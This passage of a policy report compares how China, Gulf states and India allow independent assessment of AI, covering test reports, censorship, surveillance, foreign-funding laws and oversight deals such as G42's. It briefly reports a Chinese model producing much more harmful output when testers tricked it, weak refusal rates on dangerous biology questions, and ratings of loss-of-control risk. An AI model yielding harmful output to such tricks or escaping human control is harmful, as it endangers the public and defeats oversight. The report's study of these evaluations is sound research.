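CAICT publishes test results, but ChinAI found that it had removed the companies' names from most of them. One report describes "a domestic reasoning large model" whose harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to trick it. A hospital choosing a chatbot can't find out which model this was, though the developer presumably knows. CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 round and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. A list of certificates would show customers which models had passed, but not necessarily which had failed.

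In November 2025 Concordia AI launched a platform that tracks models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It compares what a model can do with how well its safeguards work, so a capable model with weak safeguards gets a high risk rating. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first results. Over the previous year, the highest risk rating had risen by 50 percent for loss of control and 38 percent for biology. In one test of harmful biological questions, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the questions.

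Concordia reported that the American GPT and Claude families had stayed at low risk in all four areas, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models had risen steeply. A Chinese organisation had publicly rated some American models safer than some Chinese ones, and it kept publishing afterwards. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched the platform's second version on 19 July 2026 at the Shanghai conference, where President Xi Jinping had just given the opening speech. AI Safety in China reported that risk ratings had risen severalfold by then and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

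So the government tolerates unflattering findings about named Chinese companies, at least when they concern frontier safety. Concordia's own independence depends partly on who funds it and whether it could do without official goodwill. It has also worked closely with a state-backed developer, Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a risk-management framework that the two published together in 2025. But many of Concordia's ratings come from published tests such as CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, so other researchers can repeat the tests and compare results.

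Most results about political censorship come from abroad. Human Rights in China (HRIC), a group based in New York, asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen massacre. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) reports that the model avoided both questions and suggested changing the subject, but answered directly when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. HRIC asked only a handful of questions and did not test the model systematically, but the result agrees with larger studies. Some of those evasions would presumably count as correct refusals under the Chinese standard, so the behaviour that HRIC reports as a fault may help a model pass testing in China.

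Researchers inside China who want to share findings with foreigners also risk being suspected of passing on intelligence. HRIC cites a China Digital Times analysis of three years of social media posts from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The analysis found that the ministry had slowly widened its idea of what foreign spies might be after to cover most of everyday life, from dating apps to sea turtles. Police software is probably included. A researcher can't easily know in advance whether sending a colleague in Europe some error rates will be treated as science or as spying, and many would probably decide not to send them.

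### What people may argue about

Human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang gives the fullest account of the limits on discussion in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026). Wang acknowledges that people in China can complain about AI. They write about scams and lost jobs, and they widely discussed a court ruling that it was unlawful for a company to dismiss an employee because AI had taken over his work. But the state has censored articles that urged it to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned of falling quality in the creative industries.

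Those deletions are a little surprising because in 2011 censors mostly left criticism of policy online unless it could lead to protests, which an essay on AI and the quality of films seems unlikely to do. Censorship may have widened since then, or officials may protect AI more than other policies because so much of the national economic plan depends on it. A few examples aren't enough to settle this, since they don't show how many similar articles the censors left online.

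Lao Dongyan's case fits the older pattern better. Lao, who teaches law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticised facial recognition in the city's subway in 2019. More recently she warned that big-data surveillance and a proposed national digital identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities quickly deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. She hadn't called for a protest, but she had questioned the state's surveillance tools, and censors in 2011 already barred criticism of their own work.

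A critic in another country might have found allies in a digital rights group or a trade union. Wang writes that since Xi came to power in 2012, the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. It didn't do this because of AI, but as a result users can complain about a product only as individuals. Nobody can collect complaints from a thousand people harmed by a faulty system, pay a statistician to look for a pattern and take the findings to court.

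Company founders are also careful. Wang traces this to cases like Jack Ma's. Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators. Some founders seem to have become more open since she wrote. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre on international security, notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have begun to speak publicly about human-level AI and the safety testing it would need.

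### The experts who built an institute

Andrew Yao, another Tsinghua professor and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has said more alarming things about AI than Lao without getting into trouble. He told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI could become a new species far more powerful than people. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Xi praised him in a public letter the same year. Yao was talking about machines that might escape human control, which the party also fears, while Lao was talking about what the state does with machines firmly under its control.

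*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Yao and a few others turned their concern into an institution. The group included Xue Lan, who advises the government on AI policy, Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2023 leading Chinese scientists signed international warnings about AI, and China took part in the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes there, and the Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. In July 2024 the party leadership endorsed an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without saying which risks it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute.

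The China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted in Paris in February 2025, is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the government didn't have to choose between them. Its main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. The British institute, by contrast, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Fu said that the association had government support, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

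Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, think these experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe. But the experts' influence comes from their standing with officials, which they could lose by taking up a cause like Lao's. A foreign scientist who meets them learns what well-informed Chinese researchers think about runaway AI, but they have good reason to be less frank about policing.

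### Are people in China content with AI?

In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Wang doubts that a lack of public demand explains why China has few independent critics. She argues that opinion in China forms in a censored environment, where accounts that contradict the state's aims rarely circulate, and that people have few ways to organise around any worries they have.

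The survey answers could mislead in two ways. Respondents might hide their real opinion out of caution, or they might answer honestly but know only what the censors let through. Caution alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the question is fairly harmless and people in China complain openly about AI and jobs. If the true Chinese figure were 35 percent, as in the United States, just over half of the respondents with doubts about AI (34 of every 65) would have had to give a false answer to raise it to 69 percent.

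Filtered information is harder to rule out as an explanation for Chinese optimism. Americans have read about lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, and about campaigns against data centres. Chinese readers see far less organised criticism of their own companies and almost no criticism of police technology. But there are also ordinary reasons for optimism. Wang herself observes that many Chinese users readily take up a tool if it is useful and cheap. Comparing China with countries at a similar stage of development that have a freer press would help test the explanation. If people there were just as optimistic, censorship would explain little of the difference between Chinese and American attitudes.

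Even if the 69 percent all answered honestly, their answers would be weak evidence of what they think about surveillance. A person can like a free translation app, dislike facial recognition cameras and still say that the benefits of "AI" outweigh the risks. The survey question combines the two, although the government allows much more criticism of apps than of surveillance.

### What happens after a finding

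Regulators can act quickly on forbidden content by warning the provider, ordering corrections within a set time and suspending the service if the provider refuses. A bad result in a frontier safety test doesn't automatically trigger any of these steps. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations influence whether regulators approve a model. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies China's AI rules, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that frontier regulation relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". The regulation doesn't require companies to have testers regularly attack their models in search of weaknesses.

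Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. A few also joined the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024, under which developers promise to publish the level of risk at which they would act. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept those promises, though companies elsewhere had a mixed record too. Graylin, who spoke to people in Chinese laboratories in July 2026, found that they generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules.

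Findings about severe risks can still influence policy slowly, through people the leadership trusts. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the experts around the new association may have influenced Xi's views. The timing fits, but Chinese leaders could have drawn the same conclusions from foreign research or from DeepSeek's sudden success. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a wider academic debate that was intense but seems to have had limited influence on policy.

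### The Chinese case for a state-led system

Chinese officials say they want both development and security, and the 2023 measures provide for "tolerant and cautious" supervision. Technical standards suit that aim because a committee can revise them every year as models change, while a law takes much longer to change. State media presented version 2.0 of the safety framework as part of this approach. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a change from a fixed list of risks to supervision throughout a system's life.

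Many Chinese experts also feel they have little to learn from Washington. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, they point out that China already has rules covering many agencies and industries, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. They ask why Americans should lead the AI safety conversation. Some laboratory staff add that American limits on chip exports leave them with less computing power for testing. This argument suits their interests, but testing a large model does take a lot of computing power.

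The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and obey each other's laws. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, objects that such documents leave little room for organisations outside government and hardly mention freedom of expression. A Chinese official might answer that foreign-funded critics have their own interests, and that elected governments also keep outsiders away from their intelligence services.

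The strongest point in favour of the Chinese system is its speed. Wang concedes that Beijing can move fast against products it considers harmful, such as chatbots designed to make lonely people dependent on them, while American parents have had to go to court. The state can protect people from companies because it controls those companies, but it offers much less protection to someone whom a police algorithm has wrongly flagged, because she would have to complain to the same government that runs the algorithm.

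## The Gulf states: published principles, punished critics and conditions on chips

Unlike China's chatbot rules, Saudi Arabia's AI principles cover state surveillance systems, at least on paper. Under these principles, which apply to every public body, nobody should use AI for mass surveillance, but there are no penalties for violations. In the neighbouring United Arab Emirates (UAE), prosecutors have used a human rights campaigner's messages to foreign organisations as evidence against him. Yet the UAE has accepted American checks on G42, its leading AI company, because it wanted American investment and chips.

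### What the principles forbid

The Saudi Data and AI Authority's *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), known in English as the AI Ethics Principles, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. A spam filter faces no restrictions, while a system that seriously endangers basic rights needs a conformity assessment. The document forbids systems with "unacceptable" risk, including those that give people social scores, exploit children or manipulate behaviour in harmful ways. Under a separate rule, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

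The rule on profiling is much looser. An organisation may build a system that profiles individuals or groups if its own chief data officer approves, or if a code from the sector's regulator allows it. An official within the police could therefore approve profiling that scores residents by how likely they are to commit a crime. The scores might still amount to mass surveillance, but the principles don't define that term. Riyadh has put more than 1,600 AI cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior", according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf*. The principles name no independent body to decide whether such cameras are a public safety measure or mass surveillance.

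The Arab Center also writes that Gulf frameworks exempt security uses. The Saudi principles define their scope as covering all public bodies and don't mention such an exemption there. LegalcommunityMENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* reports that the authority removed an exception or waiver that an earlier version contained. This may make little difference to someone wrongly flagged by a police system, since the principles give her no way to make the police comply.

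*The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the UAE government, is shorter and vaguer. It lists twelve principles, including safety, privacy, human oversight and "peaceful coexistence with AI". It "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks", but it doesn't ban any particular use, name a regulator or set a penalty. It has no security exemption, but has little need for one because it imposes no duties.

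### Who checks the systems

Lawyers describe the Saudi authority's powers differently. Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law*, write that the principles are not legally binding and that they know of no specific power to enforce them. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Saudi Arabia*, calls the authority the principles' "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority". Both descriptions may be fair, because the authority can monitor and audit organisations, but the principles give it no power to fine them.

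Penalties can come from other laws. An organisation that breaks the data protection law faces a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), and double that for a repeat offence. The same law allows up to two years in prison for anyone who unlawfully discloses sensitive data to harm the person concerned or for personal benefit. That shouldn't apply to an honest researcher who has obtained police records, but she would have to trust a court to believe her about her motives. Saudi Arabia still has no law specifically on AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. A draft "AI Hub Law" from April 2025 dealt instead with foreign organisations' data, which they could have kept in the kingdom under their own countries' laws.

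The government created the authority to promote AI, so it is not a detached supervisor. It runs a national centre that develops AI systems and advises the government. It also built a platform that analyses government data to support official decisions, so it would be examining its own work if it audited that platform.

Organisations do most of the checking themselves, and each appoints its own AI assessor. They can register with the authority and report the results of internal or external assessments, and the authority can reward them with "motivational badges". Registration is voluntary, so an organisation that expects a poor result can choose not to register, and the public can't tell it from one that never considered it.

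In April 2026 the authority added a national risk management framework. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* explains that an organisation rates the likelihood of each harm from 1 (less than a 1 percent chance per year) to 4 (50 percent or more), rates its severity from 1 to 4, and multiplies the two numbers. A score of up to 2 is low risk, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high and 16 is catastrophic.

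Loss of basic rights gets the top severity rating, so a police force assessing its own risk-scoring system would presumably have to enter a 4. But the force also estimates the likelihood, and if it puts the chance of such a loss below 1 percent, the result is 1 × 4 = 4, a medium risk. An outside assessor who found that people were losing their rights every year would score the same system 4 × 4 = 16. The framework calls for organisations to monitor error rates after launch but sets no rules for testing models. Its worked example, a government office that drafts internal reports with a language model, lists eight risks, all medium. A police system would have better shown how the method handles a hard case.

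### Who helped write the strategies

Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, compared the AI strategies of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait. They analyzed the strategies by theme and looked for signs that people outside government had taken part. Governments dominated in all six countries. Saudi Arabia and the UAE increasingly consulted companies and universities, but civil society had a limited role across the region.

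The UAE did relatively well in this comparison. Its main outside participants included G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. But the country's national security adviser oversees G42, so a meeting between the government and "the private sector" may bring together people who already answer to the same leaders.

Qatar's strategy mentions working with outside groups but doesn't explain how. It was the only one of the six not to list transparency among its ethical principles, and it calls for AI rules that fit Qatari "social, cultural, and religious norms". Qatar passed a data protection law in 2016, five years before the UAE's federal law, but the researchers found that it still needed to connect this law to its AI policy.

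All six countries had accepted UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. Albous and colleagues call the Gulf approach "soft regulation" and warn of "ethicswashing", in which a government announces principles but does little to enforce them. They acknowledge that informal practices, such as a ministry phoning a professor for advice, can be absent from documents.

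The three academics who made these criticisms work in Kuwait, in Bahrain and at a school of government in Dubai, and they published under their own names. Academics in the Gulf can evidently criticise AI policy in general terms. But these three worked from published documents, so they didn't need police records or statements from people harmed by a police system.

### Ahmed Mansoor's messages

In 2018 a court sentenced Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner, to ten years in prison. In 2024 he received another 15 years in a mass trial with 52 other defendants, on a charge of setting up and running a secret terrorist organisation. The others received between ten years and life. According to the Arab Center, the evidence against Mansoor came from his emails and WhatsApp messages with groups such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. Before his imprisonment, someone had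 repeatedly targeted him with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli firm NSO Group, according to the digital rights group SMEX.

Although the case was not about AI, a foreign assessor studying how the Emirati police use AI would need people in the country to send the same kinds of messages. A clerk in a Dubai police office might have a spreadsheet showing how often the cameras flag the wrong person. If she sent it to a university in Europe through an encrypted app, spyware on her phone would still let someone read it. A professor there could promise to keep her name out of the report, but not that nobody else had seen the file. If she thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a ten-year sentence, her expected punishment is about 36 days in prison, and few people would take that risk to improve a stranger's statistics.

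This fear also distorts the evidence that does get out, because the people most willing to talk have often left the country already. If an assessor interviews 40 exiles and 30 say the police system wrongly flagged them, she learns that the problem exists, but not whether it affects one resident in ten or one in ten thousand. Migrant workers, who make up 88 percent of the UAE's population according to the Arab Center, may be the hardest group to hear from. The center expects them to suffer most from the system's errors and to have the least chance of redress.

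Leaving the country doesn't always make people safe. Pegasus spyware reportedly infected the phones of friends and relatives of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living abroad, shortly before his murder at the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018. A foreign group that collects testimony from exiles therefore has to protect the exiles' phones and those of the people they call at home.

### What outsiders could test

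When a system is available abroad, an assessor may not need a source inside its home country. People around the world could download ToTok, a messaging app from an Emirati firm. In 2019 a *New York Times* investigation found that the app tracked users' conversations, movements and relationships, and app stores removed it. Its developers denied that it was a spying tool.

Every step of this assessment could take place beyond the UAE's reach. The journalists could get the app without asking an Emirati official, they published in New York, and the app stores decided how to respond. The Arab Center also suggests that ToTok may have been a tool of state intelligence, because of its ties to DarkMatter, a firm linked to a secret Emirati intelligence programme. That is harder to establish than what an app collects, because people examining a phone can see what data leaves it but not who reads it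 later.

The UAE's city surveillance offers no such opportunity. SMEX reports that Oyoon, a Dubai Police programme, reached its target of 300,000 cameras by 2023 and uses AI to recognise faces, read number plates and analyse behaviour. If it checked a million faces a day and wrongly matched one in 10,000, it would point the police to 100 wrong people every day. An assessor would need the police's own records to learn the real figure, as with the monitoring system in Xinjiang. The Arab Center warns that such a system may misidentify darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned men. The warning is reasonable because face recognition systems elsewhere have shown this pattern, but it is not a measurement of Oyoon.

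In December 2024, Saudi Arabia hosted the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting for governments, companies and civil society, in Riyadh. The forum promoted responsible AI through a "Riyadh AI Declaration". SMEX describes a controversy over surveillance and repression, in which critics contrasted the declaration with the kingdom's use of Pegasus spyware against activists. Saudi Arabia could endorse responsible AI without giving these critics access to its own systems.

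### The conditions G42 accepted

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, as the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reported. The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft (2024) called it binding and said that both companies would follow American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity.

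Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) reports that a joint compliance committee meets every quarter and that both governments oversee the agreement. G42 and its affiliates also stopped doing business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which names people and organisations subject to American trade restrictions. The Abu Dhabi Media Office repeated these terms to its own audience in *G42 and Microsoft to establish two research centres in Abu Dhabi*, an announcement about progress on responsible AI.

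The UAE, which punishes people for writing to Amnesty, has allowed the United States to help oversee G42, a company close to the UAE's own security leadership. The United States could ask for this because it controls exports of the most advanced AI chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

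These checks serve American interests first. Washington is competing with China for influence over technology in the Gulf, and it wants to know who can use the chips and whether the technology is reaching a company on its list. An inspector would not learn the error rate of a police camera even by counting every chip in a data centre and reading every sales contract.

Microsoft isn't an independent assessor by the usual standards either, since it owns part of G42 and has a seat on its board. It has a strong reason to catch breaches of export rules, because American authorities could punish it too, but much less reason to look for harm to Emirati citizens, particularly if the likely culprit is a government whose goodwill it needs.

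The text of the assurance agreement doesn't appear to be public, so it's hard to judge how thorough the checks are. A quarterly committee could examine original records and interview engineers, or just read G42's summaries. Confidentiality probably made the deal easier for the UAE to accept, since inspectors can report a problem to the two governments without telling Emirati citizens.

The agreement still shows that the UAE will accept outside checks if the reward is large enough, the inspectors come from a powerful partner and the results can stay private. Human Rights Watch can't offer a government chips or promise to keep its findings private.

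### The Gulf governments' case

Gulf governments see AI as a source of income after oil. Meenagh and colleagues count 66 of the 96 strategic objectives in Vision 2030, Saudi Arabia's development plan, as concerning data and AI. The kingdom has committed $20 billion to AI by 2030, and the UAE hopes for as much as $91 billion in growth from AI. Flexible guidance suits these plans because governments can revise it quickly, as with China's technical standards, and new companies can start work without a large legal department.

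Emirati officials also argue that principles help people trust AI. In Zawya's *The Artificial Intelligence Office launches the UAE Charter*, the minister responsible for AI says the charter will provide high standards of safety and privacy and increase society's trust in AI. *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the government, links the charter to the country's aim of becoming a global AI hub. Saudi Arabia is willing to join scientific work on risks that all governments share. An official of its data authority told Saudi Gazette that the authority had contributed, along with experts from 30 countries, to the first international scientific report on advanced AI safety.

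The governments argue that cameras and predictive software protect stability by preventing crime, an approach UAE officials call "proactive safety". It may well work, and many residents may welcome it, but someone would have to measure its effects. An independent study would help the police prove their case if they are right. It could compare crime in districts that got the cameras early with crime in similar districts that got them later, and count the false alarms in both.

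There is also a good argument for developing and testing AI locally. SMEX, a strong critic of Gulf surveillance, points out that Western companies often handle Arabic badly. Meta has removed legitimate Arabic content, partly because its moderators had little training in local dialects. A foreign assessor who doesn't know the dialect could make the same mistakes. This is a reason to include local experts in an assessment. A Saudi linguist can still be independent of the Saudi government if the government allows it.

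Critics answer that principles without enforcement mainly improve a state's image. The Arab Center argues that the weakness is deliberate, because governments have little incentive to strengthen institutions that would restrain them. The critics' view explains why Saudi Arabia could adopt such a strict rule on mass surveillance, which doesn't restrict the police if nobody can enforce it. The principles may still be useful, because a hospital or bank may follow them to satisfy the Saudi authority or a foreign partner, and Gowling WLG expects the 2026 framework to influence how officials enforce other laws. Better evidence of good faith would be a case in which the authority stopped a government system for breaking the principles and published its reasons.

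The Arab Center thinks the principles could be useful to campaigners. A state that has promised not to use AI for mass surveillance has conceded that surveillance needs a justification, and foreign groups can hold it to that promise. But they would first need someone in the country to document how the state uses the cameras and risk prosecution for telling them.

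## India: open summits, contested access and foreign-funding law

In February 2024 someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of policies "some experts have characterised as fascist", according to datenschutz notizen's *A tale of two advisories*. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March his ministry told online platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to users in India, but it dropped the demand two weeks later.

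People in India can criticise AI policy openly, and ministers sometimes give way. But outsiders have a much harder time getting the money and records they need to test the state's own use of AI.

### A permission rule that lasted two weeks

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued the advisory weeks before a general election. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) reports that the advisory also told platforms to prevent bias, avoid threats to the electoral process and label synthetic media. "Unreliable" models would have needed the ministry's permission, but the advisory didn't define the word. An engineer might apply it to a model that invents drug doses, and a minister to one that repeats criticism of Modi.

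The timing doesn't prove that Gemini's answer caused the advisory. MeitY had already sent platforms two advisories in late 2023, the first about deepfakes, and had good reason to worry about faked videos before an election. But a company reading the new advisory just after Chandrasekhar's outburst could easily conclude that a "tested" model was one that avoided awkward answers about politicians.

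Sinha also doubts that the advisory was lawful. It cited no law that let the ministry demand prior approval, and advisories in India can only explain existing law. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said that the rule applied only to "significant" platforms and that asking permission would protect them from liability. Sinha asks why startups couldn't also seek permission if it offered that protection.

Startups had complained that only large companies could afford the testing and paperwork. On 15 March a second advisory dropped the requirements for permission and status reports, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the reversal as a sign of agility, though he notes that the ministry still expected companies to guard against deepfakes.

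Chinese companies still have to file their chatbots with the state, while Indian companies got rid of a similar demand in two weeks by complaining in public, mostly about costs. The episode shows that MeitY listens to business, but it is weaker evidence of how the ministry would treat a researcher who published a study of political bias in chatbots.

### Guidelines that rely on volunteers

In July 2025 MeitY set up a committee to write national guidelines, which it released that November. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) list "Innovation over Restraint" as one of seven principles and conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law at this stage. They rely on existing laws and regulators to handle most problems and on companies to handle the rest voluntarily.

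The guidelines suggest that companies publish the results of attacks on their own models and have auditors confirm their claims, while competitors and civil society "observe and report violations". China's chatbot rules don't invite organised groups to monitor companies. The Indian guidelines do, but those groups get no right to see a company's model or data. The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents, to which individuals could report harm. It was only a medium-term goal in February 2026, according to PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office.

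In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, Gupta (2026) objects that India's AI policy documents leave out policing and welfare, where a mistake can put someone in jail or deny a family food. Gupta, a lawyer, founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group.

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems in November 2026. They sort systems into four levels of risk and make no exceptions for small firms at the higher levels. But the guidelines don't specify their legal basis, when they apply or the consequences of ignoring them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). Companies could have objected on the same grounds as in 2024.

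By then the government had changed its mind about needing a law. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that on 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes. Two weeks later he said AI's risks now justified legislation, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). In November the Gujarati outlet Akila News reported that the government was considering compulsory safety tests before companies release the most powerful models. By 6 December the paper was late, and MeitY cited developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

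### What the AI Safety Institute can do

The government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre works through universities, research bodies and companies. The institute belongs to IndiaAI, the government's main AI programme, which also promotes Indian AI.

In May 2025 IndiaAI invited universities, companies, trusts, startups and government agencies to apply as partners if they had technical expertise and suitable equipment. A rights group organised as a trust could therefore, in principle, have applied. Each partner sets up its own "cell", and the institute decides what work the cell does. A university cell testing Gemini would be independent of Google, but it would depend on a government programme for its assignment and grant. It would need the institute's agreement to test a police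 system instead.

The institute's published mandate covers research, benchmarks, guidelines and training. It gives the institute no power to demand a model from a company, investigate an accident or delay a release, and no duty to publish test results. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of parliament, asked whether the institute would be an adviser or a regulator, and how the government would choose its members. MeitY's reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answered neither question. It listed planned data laboratories in 27 towns and said the ministry had consulted industry, academics and civil society about the institute's design.

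An annex to the reply was more encouraging. It listed eight responsible AI projects that the government had selected, including ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for "participatory algorithmic auditing" from an organisation listed as Civic Data Labs. Anyone who could get the data could use such a toolkit to examine an algorithm, including one that a ministry runs.

Twenty months after the announcement, Hindustan Times' opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was still calling for one. The headline suggests the existing body had made little impression as a tester. Specialists interviewed for Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) also wanted more testing. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, which might well profit from compulsory tests, called for an independent regulator that could order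 tests and delay releases. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the firm TalentiFi-X, opposed a blanket law because India mostly uses other countries' models, but he too thought the country needed independent testing more than another set of principles.

### Asking the state for records

An assessor who wants to test a welfare system can start with India's Right to Information Act of 2005, which lets citizens request records from public bodies. Suppose a state food department cancels 100,000 ration cards after a computer match suggests the holders own cars, then restores 6,000 because families complained. The department can release those totals without naming anyone, and an assessor can conclude from them that at least 6 percent of the cancellations were wrong. But the 6,000 doesn't include wronged families who never complained, perhaps because they couldn't read the notice or afford the trip to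 the office.

A researcher could find the true error rate by drawing 500 cancelled cards at random and visiting the families, but she would need their names and addresses. The original act let officials withhold personal information if it had no link to public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason. The data protection law of 2023 replaced this with a plain exemption for personal information. This gives officials a simpler reason to refuse, though they can still release a record when the public interest outweighs the harm, so the researcher might win an appeal.

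Gupta writes that transparency activists agree the change has "fundamentally weakened" the right to information. He also criticises the law for letting the government exempt public bodies from data protection rules and for making no exception for journalists. Families have a real interest in keeping their addresses private. A careful government could protect that interest by letting approved researchers visit them under confidentiality rules, similar to those many statistical offices use for sensitive data.

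Information from the police and intelligence services is even harder to get. The 2005 act exempts a list of security agencies, except for information about allegations of corruption or human rights violations, and state governments can exempt their own agencies. In 2023 the central government added CERT-In, which advises companies on how to audit AI, to the list, so it doesn't have to answer ordinary requests about its work.

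### Money from abroad

Visiting 500 families also costs money, and few Indian donors pay for research that might embarrass a ministry. A foreign foundation might pay for it, but the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 requires an organisation to register with the Home Ministry, or get its permission, before accepting foreign donations. The ministry can cancel a registration or suspend it during an investigation, and a suspension largely cuts off the money.

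Parliament tightened its foreign-funding law in 2020. A registered group can now spend at most 20 percent of its foreign money on administration, down from 50 percent, or 2 million rupees from a grant of 10 million. The rules exempt the salaries of people who collect or analyse field data for a research organisation, so the group could pay its statistician from the other 8 million. But it has to pay its rent, accountants and lawyers from the 2 million, and an appeal over a refused information request could use up much of that.

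The ban on passing foreign money to other organisations may matter more. A Delhi institute with good statisticians might want to pay a village group whose members speak the local language and know which families lost their cards. Since 2020 it has not been allowed to do this with foreign donations, even if both groups are registered. It has to hire its own interviewers or find Indian money.

In January 2024 the Centre for Policy Research, one of India's best-known think tanks, lost its registration under the foreign-funding law. The government accused it of using foreign donations for current affairs programming, which the law forbids, and the centre denied wrongdoing. Policy research is hard to distinguish from current affairs. A report on errors in a police system could be called either, especially if it came out before an election.

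The law doesn't count fees for ordinary commercial services as donations, so a foreign company can pay an Indian firm to test a chatbot. Groups that rely on Indian donations don't need to register. The government defends the law by arguing that foreign money shouldn't influence Indian politics, a concern many democracies share. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld the 2020 changes and ruled that nobody has a fundamental right to receive foreign donations. The studies of funding restrictions described earlier suggest that governments often have political reasons for such laws, but the Indian law long predates the current debate about AI.

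### Hari Prasad and the voting machine

In 2010 Hari Prasad, an engineer from Hyderabad, worked with J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, the Dutch technologist Rop Gonggrijp and others to examine a real Indian electronic voting machine, which an anonymous source had given them. India's Election Commission had never disclosed the machines' full design or allowed a rigorous independent security test, though it considered them tamper-proof.

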